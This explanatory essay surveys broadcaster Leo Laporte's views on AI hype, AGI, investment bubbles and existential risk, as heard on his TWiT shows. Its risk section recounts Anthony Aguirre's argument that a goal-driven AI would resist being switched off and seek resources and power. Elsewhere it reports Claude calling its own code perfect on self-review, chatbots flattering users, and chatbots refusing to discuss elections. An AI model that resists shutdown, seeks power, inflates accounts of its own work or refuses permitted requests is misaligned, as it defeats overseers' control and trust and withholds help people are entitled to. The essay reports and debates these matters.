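# Leo Laporte on AI hype, risk and regulation

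## Who Leo Laporte is and where he talks about AI

Leo Laporte (born 1956) is an American technology broadcaster. He has explained computers to general audiences since the early 1990s, first on radio, then on cable television, and since 2005 through TWiT, the podcast network he founded and owns. He talks about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly on two of its weekly shows. *This Week in Tech*, the flagship show that gave the network its name, is a Sunday round table on technology news. *Intelligent Machines*, called *This Week in Google* until early 2025, is mainly about AI. His books, which he stopped publishing in 2006, are consumer guides and almanacs, so the sources for his views on AI are recordings and transcripts of him talking.

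### Thirty years of explaining computers

Laporte studied Chinese history at Yale but dropped out in his third year to go into radio. From 1977 to 1998 he hosted talk and interview programs on the San Francisco stations KGO, KSFO and KNBR. Computers were a sideline at first. He started with an Atari 400, reviewed Macintosh software for *Byte* in 1984, and from 1985 to 1988 ran MacQueue, one of the first dial-up message boards only for Macintosh users. He was a general-interest midday host until Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show grew popular, which led him to look for another subject and make computers his living. In January 1991 he started *On Computers*, a syndicated talk show that more than 60 stations carried, and he stayed with it until July 1994.

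Laporte then worked in television, winning a regional Emmy in 1997 for playing Dev Null, a motion-capture character on the MSNBC program *The Site*. A year later he joined ZDTV, a cable channel about computing that became TechTV, where he co-hosted *The Screen Savers* and *Call for Help*. Comcast bought the channel in 2004. In January of that year, Laporte had started a new radio program on KFI in Los Angeles, *The Tech Guy*, which mixed listeners' calls with interviews and his own opinions on the news. It went into national syndication in February 2007, and more than 200 stations eventually carried it. He hosted his last new episode on December 18, 2022, when ChatGPT was less than three weeks old, so nearly everything he has said about the current generation of AI has been on his podcasts.

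This career explains much of how he approaches AI. He didn't train as an engineer or a scientist, and his work has mostly been to find out what new products do and explain them to people outside the industry. "I'm a technology enthusiast and I enjoy talking to people," he says in Memberful's *Scaling a Podcasting Network*, a customer profile by the company whose software runs TWiT's memberships. His enthusiasm leads him to adopt AI tools early and try out the ones he discusses. Because he enjoys talking to people, he is a genial interviewer, more likely to encourage guests to talk than to press them for a definite answer.

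### How the network pays for itself

TWiT grew out of a conversation Laporte recorded at a reunion with former TechTV colleagues during the January 2005 Macworld Expo. According to Memberful, the recording drew 20,000 downloads. A weekly show followed in April. Laporte at first promised to keep it free of advertising, but the network took on sponsors in September 2006. He later put the network's 2016 revenue at almost $10 million.

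That income later fell. Eighteen years after its founding, TWiT announced layoffs in *A Heartfelt Farewell*, writing that podcasts had multiplied since the start of the pandemic while advertisers had dwindled. The company had once produced more than 30 shows and employed as many as 30 people besides its hosts, but about half of that staff remained.

The company had started Club TWiT, a paid membership, in 2021. Members get the shows without advertisements, some extra programs and a private chat server. The club has helped, but in a year of weak advertising Lisa Laporte, the chief executive, told The Verge's Hot Pod newsletter that sponsors brought in 90 percent of gross revenue and the club 10 percent. At the end of 2023, TWiT (2023) counted 8,872 members, or 1.2 percent of its fans, against an original goal of 10 percent. The targets in the same post imply an audience of about 750,000. TWiT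 had also sold only 60 percent of its advertising space and needed to sell 85 percent. TWiT (2024) told its newsletter readers that by July 2024 advertising was on target but the club was still short of its goal.

On August 9, 2024, the company closed the studio in Petaluma, California, that it had used since 2016. Its staff now work remotely on both coasts, according to TWiT's *Tickets* page. TWiT (2024) said the aim was to cut overhead costs, in the notes to a members' program in which Laporte described his new attic studio. The club now costs $10 a month. It cost $7 until June 2025, when TWiT raised the price for new members, citing rising costs and tariffs.

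Laporte owns the outlet he speaks on, so he answers to no outside editor for what he says about AI, though he depends on sponsors and on listeners who mostly like technology. He also reads advertisements, including some about AI. Midway through the first *Intelligent Machines* episode, in a paid message for the security company Zscaler, he warned at length that criminals were using AI to outpace companies' defenses and recommended a product that uses AI to stop them. In a transcript, the message appears under his name and follows directly from the conversation, so a careless reader could mistake it for his own assessment of the danger.

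### From *This Week in Google* to *Intelligent Machines*

*This Week in Google* began in August 2009, when TWiT had shows about Apple and Microsoft but none about Google and cloud computing. The first hosts were Laporte, Gina Trapani and the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis. Trapani left in 2015. Stacey Higginbotham was the third host from May 2016 to August 2023, and Paris Martineau, a reporter, replaced her that October, according to the history on TWiT's *Intelligent Machines* page.

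TWiT adopted the new name at the end of January 2025, and Laporte first used it on the air in episode 805, recorded on February 5. Some accounts wrongly give the year as 2024. The renamed show continued the old one's episode numbering and kept its feed and web page, so existing subscribers received it automatically.

Laporte gave his reasons for the change at the start of that episode. He said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 805 transcript* (2025) that AI was "probably the most important thing to happen in technology" since the internet or the personal computer. He also raised comparisons to the industrial revolution and, with a nod to Jarvis, the printing press. He found AI very hard to understand and suspected that people who work in the field are sometimes puzzled by it too, so he wanted to invite them on and ask them about it. He joked that the main reason was to get rid of the flutes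 in the old theme tune. He added that the hosts had already been talking about AI a great deal for a couple of years, so the new name partly reflected what the show already covered.

He chose "intelligent machines" over a name with "AI" in it because he wanted to cover more than chatbots, since people were now surrounded by devices of every kind with some intelligence in them. Mike Elgan, a technology writer sitting in for Martineau, agreed, roughly estimating that 90 percent of what is really new in AI is science and medicine, which the public misses because it equates AI with ChatGPT. The phrase comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* Laporte credited when he looked back on the year in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025).

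Laporte's account on New Year's Eve was plainer than the one he gave in February. He said Google was still interesting, but mainly for its AI, and that many other companies were also doing interesting things in AI. He put the idea to Jarvis and Martineau, and both supported it. He did not mention money in either account. His network had just given up its studio and kept missing its membership targets, so it may have wanted a livelier subject for financial reasons, but that is an inference.

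TWiT's *Introducing Intelligent Machines*, which announced the change, also promised that the hosts would "separate the real breakthroughs from the hype". TWiT's home page, *Tech Podcasts From People You Trust*, makes a similar promise directly under a line calling AI the most exciting revolution humanity has ever seen. This is advertising copy, and Laporte may not have written any of it, but it settles in advance much of what the hosts are supposed to find out.

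### Who is in the conversation

Each episode of *Intelligent Machines* normally opens with an interview, which Laporte calls the keynote, and then turns to the week's AI news. The first guest was Zack Kass, who had run OpenAI's go-to-market team (roughly, its sales effort) and accepted the label of accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible. Ray Kurzweil came on later in 2025 to defend his 1999 forecast that AI will match human experts by 2029.

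Other guests have come from well outside the AI companies. In August 2026 Laporte interviewed Dan O'Dowd, whose company writes operating systems for military aircraft and who founded the Dawn Project, a campaign for safer software in critical systems. O'Dowd says in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026) that his programmers do not use AI because it is too erratic for code that must never fail. Many of these guests have something to promote. Kass and Kurzweil had books, and O'Dowd has a campaign and a business in reliable software.

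The co-hosts matter more than any single guest because they respond to Laporte every week. Jarvis is an emeritus professor at the City University of New York's Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism and the author of *Hot Type* (August 2026), a book on the machine that gave rise to mass media. He has long held that fears about new media tend to be moral panics, or public alarm out of proportion to the evidence. Martineau is an investigative journalist at Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, as Laporte's greeting in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript* (2026) confirms. The show's page still lists Martineau at her former employer, the news site The Information, and Jarvis as head of a center for entrepreneurial journalism, a post he no longer holds.

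Laporte is the only regular host of *This Week in Tech*, and the panel changes every Sunday. On October 18, 2026, for example, TWiT's *The 10-Day Reply Guy* (2026) featured Gina Smith, his co-author on a 1995 computer book, and the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis. The page for TWiT's *This Week in Tech* lists the futurist Amy Webb and the journalists Iain Thomson and Alex Wilhelm among the frequent panelists. The show covers AI alongside phones, privacy and other news of the week, although AI sometimes dominates, as in an August 2026 episode titled "Is AI Moving Too Fast?"

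*Intelligent Machines* is the better place to follow Laporte's views over time, because Jarvis has been arguing with him since 2009 and knows what he said last month. *This Week in Tech* exposes his views to a wider range of people, but a panelist who appears a few times a year is less likely to notice that he has changed his mind.

### What the transcripts can show

TWiT publishes transcripts of both shows. Those of *Intelligent Machines* carry a warning that they are AI-generated and may not be word for word, and they do contain errors. The transcript of episode 805 misspells Elgan's name as "Elgin" and renders the AI researcher Yann LeCun as "John". In a 2025 interview, Kurzweil is transcribed as saying that AI will match every expert "by 2020", but the rest of the interview makes it clear that he said 2029.

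Mistakes about who is speaking do more harm. In July 2026, the software attributed Laporte's introduction of Martineau to Martineau herself. A week later, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 881 transcript* (2026), it split his opening sentence between the two of them. Those cases are easy to spot, but there is a more serious one in the interview with Kass. Laporte has just pointed out that people have broken through the safeguards of every AI system on the market. His next line stops after "Yeah, there's no", and the following line, under Kass's name, begins "AI safety is an illusion". The two fragments read like one sentence of Laporte's, but Kass may have interrupted him. People may well want to quote the remark as Laporte's position, and the only way to tell who said it is to listen to the recording.

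Laporte does not host every episode of *Intelligent Machines* or *This Week in Tech*, so an opinion from "the host" of either show may be someone else's. On *Intelligent Machines*, the journalist Jason Hiner stood in for him in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 860 transcript* (2026), from March, and Louis Maresca hosted the October episode TWiT's *It All Comes Back to Cats* (2026). On *This Week in Tech*, Father Robert Ballecer, a Jesuit priest, hosted TWiT's *Looks Like a Fish, Steers Like a Cow* (2026), recorded just after the November elections.

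Even a perfect transcript records conversation, which may not reflect Laporte's considered opinions, and much of what he says is questions. When he asked Kass whether the dangers of AI worried him, his example was a person using AI to design a toxin with no known cure. The example came from Steve Gibson, the security expert with whom Laporte hosts another TWiT show, *Security Now*. Laporte told Kass that his own first reaction to Gibson had been "so what?" About five minutes later, he read out a passage from the description of Kass's book, which promised a massive surge in human potential, and said, "I love it. Let's be optimistic." He also said during the interview that technology tends toward good things in the long run, with a few bumps along the way. This last remark is probably the closest of the three to a considered opinion, since he was neither passing on a colleague's argument nor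 being kind to a guest.

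## How capable he thinks AI is, and how much of it is hype

On December 4, 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, Laporte and his three panelists on *This Week in Tech* had it write a rap, a limerick and a sonnet, according to TWiT's *Leo Plays Around With ChatGPT* (2022). Three days later, on *This Week in Google*, he talked with Jarvis, Higginbotham and Ant Pruitt about the impressive answers people were sharing and the flaws in them, as excerpted in TWiT's *ChatGPT is Impressive... But Not Perfect* (2022).

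The earliest verdicts in his own words come from show openings over the next few months. At the end of January 2023, in TWiT's *This Week in Tech Episode 912 Transcript* (2023), he promised listeners an amazing world of new AI, along with some things "that maybe aren't so good". When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, he said it already had hundreds of applications and asked, in TWiT's *This Week in Google 707, Transcript*, whether this was the Cambrian explosion everyone had been waiting for. He answered, "Maybe, maybe it is." By 2024, in TWiT's *TWiG 772 transcript*, he was calling AI the most interesting thing going on in tech. The first two remarks are teasers, spoken in the opening seconds to keep people listening, so they would probably sound excited whatever he thought.

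He gave a much fuller account in November 2024, on the show he hosts with Steve Gibson. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, would arrive in 2025. Laporte first commented, in Security Now!'s *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), that Altman is "kind of a salesman". Gibson doubted the forecast too. He used ChatGPT instead of spending an hour searching programming sites, but he sensed no understanding behind its answers. He thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots that are trained on huge amounts of text, might be a useful dead end. He also read out the result of a 2022 survey of 352 experts, whose median estimate for AGI was around 2060.

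Laporte didn't defend Altman. He asked how anyone would recognize AGI, since he thinks the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) doesn't settle the question. He also questioned the goal, because a machine could be as useful as an AGI without being one. He had asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for other tests and liked some of the informal ones, such as walking into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, or earning a college degree in the same classes as human students. He thought AI might be close to earning the degree. A robot that could make the coffee would impress him whatever anyone called it, and he expected to see one in his lifetime. He was less impressed by existing systems. He said that holding more data than a person and working through it faster "doesn't make it intelligent". He also objected to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations",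 because the word implies that a program has a mind.

His most testable claim that day was about programming. Gibson said it would transform coding if people could describe a program casually and get back one that worked without bugs. "We're very close to that," Laporte replied. By late 2026, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People had also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The programs still have bugs, but Laporte's forecast has proved far more accurate than Gibson's suspicion that the technology might never be more than a "super spiffy search engine".

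Three months later, in the first episode of *Intelligent Machines*, he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and the printing press. But later in the episode he admitted that where it was all going felt "fairly unpredictable" to him.

### What counts as AGI

The same episode included an argument about what AGI means. Laporte read out a description of Zack Kass's book that used the term, and Jarvis asked Kass to define it. Kass wished the book had never mentioned it. "It's clearly a marketing term," he said. He defined it as "human intellectual equivalence" and thought AI had probably reached that already. The next line, which describes AI as "awfully close" and mentions the newest reasoning models, appears under Laporte's name in the transcript, but it is more likely Kass's because it continues his sentence.

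Jarvis answered with Yann LeCun's view that AI would be lucky to reach the level of a cat in the near term. He argued that a system does not have human intelligence until it knows that a ball falling off a table is still a ball. Kass replied that a cat can't make a video. Kass was looking at what a system can produce, while Jarvis and LeCun cared about whether it understands the physical world. Mike Elgan then pointed out that AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so an average across tasks could not show when it had caught up. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the question either, because it would strengthen Kass's case without showing that AI understands the physical world.

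Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, made the point more forcefully that September. She said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 835 Transcript* (2025) that people broadly agree AGI means human-level intelligence in a machine, but scientists don't agree on how to measure human intelligence, so the definition is empty. In 2019 she had asked Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, why the company was spending billions to build AGI, and he paused for about ten seconds. She thinks the companies use the term as a "rhetorical tool" to justify asking for ever more resources. Kass, who used to sell OpenAI's products, agrees with Hao, one of the company's sternest critics, on what the term is for. Laporte had reached a milder version of the same conclusion with Gibson.

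### Kurzweil's forecasts

Ray Kurzweil, who came on the show in March 2025, sets a higher bar for AGI than Kass does. He said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025) that by 2029 AI will match the experts in every field at once. He predicts that the singularity will come by 2045, when people will merge with AI and become a million times smarter. He borrows the term from physics because nobody today can see what life after it would be like.

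He bases his argument on the falling price of computation. He said that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939, and that better software multiplies the gain. Language models appeared only when computing became cheap enough to run them, and he expects the same trend to bring the remaining progress. As evidence for his method, he cites 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009, of which 86 percent were, by his own count, correct to within a year.

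Laporte accepted nearly all of this. He brought up the 86 percent before Kurzweil did and called the record "pretty accurate". Nobody asked who had graded the predictions. Kurzweil recalled a Stanford conference around 2000 where several hundred experts thought his target was a century away. Laporte said Kurzweil's date was closer "for sure". He also supported the argument with a point from Kurzweil's book, that people stop being impressed by a skill, such as playing chess or describing a picture, as soon as a computer has it.

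Laporte asked Kurzweil whether cheaper computation alone explained the progress, and Kurzweil agreed that software mattered too. Laporte also noticed that a chart of rising personal incomes dipped at the end. He wondered whether the world would get to 2045 at all, given so much political and climate disruption. Kurzweil said it would and turned to the growth of solar power, which hardly addressed the political disruption. Laporte also raised the skeptics' claim that hallucinations can't be fixed. Kurzweil said they had improved dramatically in a year and that "we understand how to get rid of" them. Laporte replied, "Oh, you do? Okay, all right," and moved on to safety.

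Martineau asked what stops large parts of the economy from collapsing as companies replace their workers, if machines will soon do practically everything better than people. Kurzweil answered that people will merge with AI. But he expects the technology to enter the brain in the 2030s, which leaves a gap of some years after 2029. He did not say until later in the interview that everybody would need a stipend.

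Laporte told Kurzweil that he was 68 and wanted to be around for the singularity. After the interview, he praised Kurzweil's optimism. He conceded that an always-connected pocket device "wasn't such a difficult thing to predict in 1999", but credited Kurzweil with being right about "this whole AI revolution". Kurzweil was early, and at the end of 2026 his date for AGI looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999. But his good record on the gadgets of 2009 is weak evidence for his claims about 2045, and Laporte never distinguished between the two.

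### What he does with AI himself

Laporte is a more exacting judge of products he has used. In February 2025 he was wearing a Bee, a $50 wrist recorder that sent everything it heard through his phone to AI systems for analysis. He demonstrated it to its makers in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 807 transcript* (2025). It gave him a daily summary of what he had done, and it had drawn 34 to-do items from his conversations, all of which he wanted to do. It had also gathered more than 470 "facts" about him, which he admitted were often trivial. Some were wrong. It attributed his wife's taste for dark roast coffee to him, and it listed him as a fan of live shows in New York because he had been watching *Saturday Night Live*. It also mixed up speakers.

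Other people's consent was a bigger problem. Ethan Sutin, one of the founders, confirmed that California law requires everyone's agreement to record a private conversation. "So we're a little bit skirting the law here," said Laporte, who added that he thought the device was better because it didn't ask for consent. A month later he told Kurzweil that its analysis was still "somewhat trivial", but that the recordings would become really valuable in a few years as AI improved. He put up with a weak product because he expected it to improve, and much of his enthusiasm for AI rests on the same expectation.

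When he used AI for programming, he could check the results at once. He had been stuck on a puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming problems, because his program worked on the sample data but failed on the real input. A member of Club TWiT suggested asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found that he was cutting off part of the input at the end of a line. "It's like having extra eyes," he told Harper Reed, an entrepreneur whose methods he had copied, when Reed visited the show in September 2025. ChatGPT had also written some JavaScript that he found very useful.

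Reed relied on these tools far more heavily, but he said that the same request made twice can produce very different results. Claude tended to declare its own code perfect when reviewing it, so he had added a step telling it to reread everything with fresh eyes. He also had it call him by a nickname. When it went back to "Harper", he knew it was no longer following his instructions, and he started over. In the same conversation, Laporte said he had been using Kagi Assistant, which lets a subscriber switch between many language models. He had decided that the choice of model hardly mattered for his searches, because the web pages that the search engine fed to the model determined the answer.

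By 2026 he was giving AI much more to do. He prepared for interviews with briefings on his guests written by Claude, which Martineau teased him for loving. He also ran an agent called Hermes and had AI perform what he called brain surgery on it, after warning it that a mistake would kill them both. He said in TWiT's *AI User Group 16* that he had been "very scared", but that it did a really good job, one step at a time. That September he showed members the system that organizes tech stories for his shows, which combines Hermes with several models, including the Chinese models Qwen and GLM, Anthropic's Fable, and Grok. TWiT's *Leo's Story Bot Schedule* (2026) labels the system "Complex & Experimental Automation".

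His other interest that fall was running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on his own machines. In August, TWiT's *Get on the Butter Box* (2026) asked whether they could outperform the leading companies' systems. In November, the tagline of TWiT's *Culling the Herd* (2026) promised the secret sauce "(and Struggles)" of AI at home. The guest was Ash Hart, whose TensorFold software was supposed to double or even quadruple its speed. Five days later, in TWiT's *Visit Mia's AI Lab* (2026), Laporte pointed Paul Thurrott, his co-host on *Windows Weekly*, to a website of setup recipes. Thurrott, who covers computers for a living, had been failing to get local AI running on laptops with Nvidia's new chips. The two compared the new era with the arrival of the iPhone, although local AI was harder to set up than the iPhone had been.

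### The doubters on the show

Martineau's doubts are mostly about quality. In July 2026 the guest was Henry Blodget, the founder of Business Insider, who a year earlier had staffed his newsletter with invented AI journalists and then dropped them. Laporte had loved the idea. Martineau asked what had gone wrong, and Blodget said he couldn't get AI to write what he wanted, partly because writing is how he finds out what he thinks. Martineau said that even the best models' prose was "missing a little something", most noticeably over the length of a book, and admitted that as a writer she was biased.

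Blodget was far more impressed by AI as a reader. Claude read his novel in 14 seconds, then disagreed with him about the hero's moral choice, as a member of a writing seminar might. It also produced a 30-page research report in six minutes, which he judged competent but not especially fresh. Laporte, who knew how readily chatbots flatter, asked how to get an honest opinion out of one. Blodget told him to ask for it, which can't be much protection if the model tends to flatter.

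The conversation also showed that Laporte's view had changed. In 2024 he had gone along with Gibson's view that there was nobody behind a chatbot's answers. He now argues on TWiT that nobody can say whether an AI is conscious, because nobody knows what consciousness is. He told Blodget that he could judge an AI only by its outputs, and that the same was true of Blodget.

In September 2026, Patrick Hillmann of Logical Intelligence, a company building an alternative to language models, raised a more basic objection. TWiT's *We Are the Neanderthals* (2026) carries the tagline "Why LLMs Fail at Complex Reasoning". The company's founder, Eve Bodnia, argues in The Generalist's *Everyone Is Betting on Bigger LLMs* that a language model recognizes and recombines patterns in language, so it can mimic reasoning but its structure prevents it from doing any. Her company's Kona is an energy-based model,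 which gives every possible answer a score, called its energy, and solves a problem by searching for the lowest score. The score is low when the parts of the answer fit together. Bodnia says Kona learns rules about the world this way and does not depend on words. In Every's *The AI Model Built for What LLMs Can't Do* (2026), she also presents the approach as a way to produce computer code that can be proved correct.

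Her point about checking answers is good, and Reed's trouble with Claude's reviews of its own work supports it. The stronger claim, that language models cannot reason at all, was already hard to reconcile with what they were doing in mathematics that fall, and it comes from a company with a rival product to sell. The show's news list that day led with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6, two new releases from the companies Bodnia thinks are on the wrong track.

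### Is it a bubble?

AI can be as capable as Laporte thinks and still be a bad investment. In the fall of 2024, Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, said in TWiT's *This Week in Google 788 transcript* that OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion, and that only $1 billion of it came from other businesses licensing its models. He argued that if the biggest company in the field earned so little that way, the market was small. Laporte asked why Zitron cared, since the people putting in $6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion were millionaires looking for a better return than the Dow Jones average.

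By July 2026 he was less relaxed. He opened the Blodget episode by asking whether this would be the year of the AI crash. Blodget had lived through the dot-com crash as the era's most famous stock analyst, and regulators later banned him from the securities industry for recommending stocks that he disparaged in private emails. Blodget said AI was "absolutely," "without question," a bubble. He doesn't think that makes the investors stupid, because nobody can know in advance which uses of a new technology will pay, and the only way to find out is to spend a great deal of money, most of which will be lost. Big companies used to waste that money out of sight in their research departments, but now they do it in public.

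Blodget said each company also has a reason to keep spending, because if OpenAI slows down and a rival raises more, the rival wins. He expected the break to come when results are very good but still fall short of what investors have priced in, as happened to Amazon in 2000. A report a few months earlier that OpenAI had missed its internal projections had unnerved him. Some customers were already switching to older, cheaper models. But he noted that much of the money now comes from corporations that generate tens of billions of dollars in cash, which was not true of the dot-com companies.

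Martineau asked how far the damage would spread through the rest of the country. Laporte asked how bad it would be, "for a friend with a pension", and then whether Blodget could email him his true thoughts. Blodget didn't know. By joking about a pension, Laporte conceded a point he had brushed aside with Zitron, since people who have never bought a share of an AI company may own plenty of them through a retirement fund.

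Before Blodget left, Jarvis had Gemini calculate what had become of one Amazon share bought at $240 in December 1998, when Blodget was recommending the stock. After splits, it had become 120 shares worth $27,198. "Okay, so it was a buy," said Laporte. Amazon was a good buy, but Blodget had just described 99 percent carnage among the internet companies of that era and named only three survivors, including Amazon.

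## Whether AI threatens humanity: the arguments on his shows

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sorts opinions about AI into four camps, which Jarvis explained in TWiT's first *Intelligent Machines* episode. Doomers think AI will destroy humanity. Gloomers worry about other damage, such as harm to the environment. Zoomers are accelerationists. Bloomers have some concerns and accept some controls but expect great benefits, and Hoffman counts himself among them.

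Zack Kass didn't like the scheme. He said that only a psychopath would want to disregard humanity, and that Hoffman had put himself "exactly where everyone would want to be". Laporte said of himself, "Sometimes I'm a doomer, sometimes I'm a psychotic zoomer." Just before that, the speaker said he was a little of all of the above, depending on his mindset. That line is labeled as Kass's in the transcript, but it is almost certainly the start of Laporte's answer.

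Laporte was joking, but his opinion of AI has been about as changeable since. Later in 2025 he told two critics of the industry, "I love AI." Martineau pointed out that 25 minutes earlier he had complained about people portraying him as a fan. He is as friendly to guests who fear AI as to guests who laugh at that fear, so the few places where he argues back are the best evidence of his own views.

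### Aguirre's case for not building it

Anthony Aguirre came on the show a week after Kurzweil, in TWiT's *Flippin' the Bird* (2025). He co-founded and runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2014 by looking at the long-term risks of AI and other technologies and now works almost entirely on AI safety. He had just written an essay, "Keep the Future Human". In it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), he argues that unchecked development of smarter-than-human systems that act on their own will "almost inevitably lead to human replacement". He still wants to keep "tool AI", which acts only when someone asks it to.

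He starts by claiming that companies will soon build systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, meaning that they will match or exceed people, work across many fields, and pursue goals by themselves. Only humans have all three now. A self-driving car has autonomy but only drives, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, only plays Go. In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, an AI-written, human-edited summary of the interview, he puts the chance of someone combining the three at "nearly 100%". His reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, already works well for making agents that pursue goals.

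Martineau doubted that technology companies could create a superintelligence. Aguirre replied that they were putting more money and talent into it than anyone had put into any other endeavor in history, and that AI kept improving on every measure. The spending proves little, since expensive projects can fail. The improvement is better evidence, and it has continued. Nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence, but Martineau's doubt is harder to hold at the end of 2026 than it was in March 2025.

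Laporte then asked why a system like that would threaten anyone. Aguirre's first reason was that it would be unpredictable. Programmers write out the steps of ordinary software, but a modern AI system's behavior comes from its training. Its makers don't fundamentally understand how it works, he said, and can't predict what it will do. Kevin Kelly, whose case against the doomers comes later in this section, strengthened this point. He expects AIs to be "artificial aliens" that sometimes reach the same answers as people by a different path, which would make them harder to predict.

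Next, Aguirre argued that almost any goal brings other goals with it. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so if it plans well enough and has no other goal, it will try to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. It will also collect resources and power, because they help with nearly any task. Aguirre compared such systems to corporations and people, who do all sorts of things to reach their goals, "some of them legal, some of them not legal".

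The coffee robot is dangerous only because its designers gave it a single goal and didn't make it obey an off switch. A robot that reliably stopped when told to would be harmless, but Aguirre thinks nobody can build one at the level of power he has in mind. He sees three options: not building autonomous general intelligence, building it under strict control, or building it without control but with human values. He recommends the first because it is the only one people know how to do.

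### Countermeasures

Kass had already given the optimist's answer to the problem of control in February, when Laporte raised the danger of someone using AI to design a new toxin. Kass said that technology that creates a threat also creates the remedy, so somebody will come up with an antidote for every toxin. He compared this to banking, where he said attacks cost less every year because banks have learned to stop them. Kurzweil made much the same argument in the interview that TWiT replayed on New Year's Eve. He said that AI's ability to thwart threats grows along with the threats, and that people who list the dangers leave this out.

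Mike Elgan objected that a remedy appears only when someone has a reason to make it. Social media companies could do something about addiction, he said, but it isn't a problem for them. Kass replied that people correct themselves in the end. An observer in 1950 might have expected Americans to drink themselves to death, he said, but young people now drink less even though every alcohol company wants to sell to them. He expects the same to happen with social media.

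Kass's examples are all of harms that people survived and learned from. A bank can improve its defenses after each fraud, and an antidote can help people who are still alive when it arrives. Countermeasures are therefore a fair answer to many kinds of misuse, but they don't address Aguirre's concern that people could lose control of AI once and not get it back. Countermeasures also work only if the defenders' AI does what the defenders want, and Aguirre says nobody knows how to ensure that.

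Laporte disputed the conclusion instead. He compared AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By that reasoning, if a rival is going to build the technology anyway, deciding not to build it may just give the rival the advantage. Aguirre partly accepted the comparison, but said that nobody today is racing against Nazis and that "we could easily not build these things".

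History supports Aguirre better than his reply did, because the German program was far from building a bomb. Fear of losing a race can push people to build something terrible even when there is hardly a race. But "easily" is too strong. The AI companies are afraid of each other, as Blodget pointed out, and many Americans are afraid of China. Even Kass, an optimist, told listeners not to install any app from a Chinese company, because the Chinese Communist Party gets the data. Laporte's objection is the best one anybody made to Aguirre on the show, but it doesn't count against Aguirre's account of the danger, because two companies can both believe that AI might kill everyone and still race each other to build it.

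### Who has to prove what

Jarvis asked Kass what he had thought about doom and safety when he worked at OpenAI. Kass said that anyone who believes the world will get a lot worse has to show why, because life has improved enormously since people lived in caves. He said that today is the best day ever to be born and that tomorrow will be better. He invited the hosts to have him back "when something goes terribly wrong to shame me", but said he would still hold the same view.

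Alex Hanna, a sociologist and one of the critics to whom Laporte professed his love of AI, disagrees about where the progress came from. She and the linguist Emily M. Bender wrote *The AI Con*, which argues that companies use hype about AI to take value from other people's work. Hanna attacked *Superagency*, by Hoffman and Greg Beato, for making fun of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines. She said that child labor ended and the weekend arrived because workers fought for these changes, not because technology advanced. (The transcript attributes her words to Kurzweil.) If she is right, the long improvement that reassures Kass happened partly because people refused to trust that things would work out.

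Another problem with using the past this way is that humanity will have a perfect record of survival until it goes extinct, however great the danger. The record is still some evidence against a sudden catastrophe, and pessimists do owe an explanation, but Aguirre offered one. In other fields, the burden of proof often falls on the builder. A regulator can require a manufacturer to show that a new airliner is safe without first proving that it will crash.

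### Jarvis on p(doom) and moral panic

Jarvis is the most consistent skeptic of the three hosts. People in AI like to compare their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Jarvis called this "an egotistical effort by certain AI boys" to say that they are powerful enough to destroy mankind. He thinks mankind is smarter than that and will figure it out. He also complained that doomers have "kind of ruined the definition" of safety by exaggerating it.

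He has a point about the word "safety." In the same episode, Laporte described how Paul Thurrott had asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT about a Mexican plan to change the country's voting system, and all three refused to discuss elections. "A lot of safety there," said Laporte. A company avoiding trouble with politicians and a researcher afraid of extinction can both call their work safety, and irritation with the company easily becomes impatience with the researcher.

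The remark about egotism draws on his old argument about moral panics. In books including *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* and *The Web We Weave*, he has argued that each new medium alarms people, who eventually absorb it into ordinary life. He described the hopeful side of this history to Kelly in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 845 transcript* (2025). From the printing press onward, he said, a technology fades into the background once it is familiar, and people other than technologists take it over. He wondered if AI's builders were doing away with their own power, since nobody needs technical training to use what they make.

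A record of false alarms is a good reason to doubt the next one, but it can't settle the matter because the alarms were about different things. People who feared novels worried about what novels would do to readers, while Aguirre worries that a powerful AI system could resist being switched off. "We'll figure this out" may be true, but it doesn't explain how. To answer Aguirre, Jarvis would have to say which step of the argument is wrong, perhaps by showing that training can make a powerful system accept being switched off.

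The charge of egotism has a similar limit, since it concerns why people say something and not whether it is right. It probably fits some developers, but it fits Aguirre badly because he wants the companies not to build their most ambitious product.

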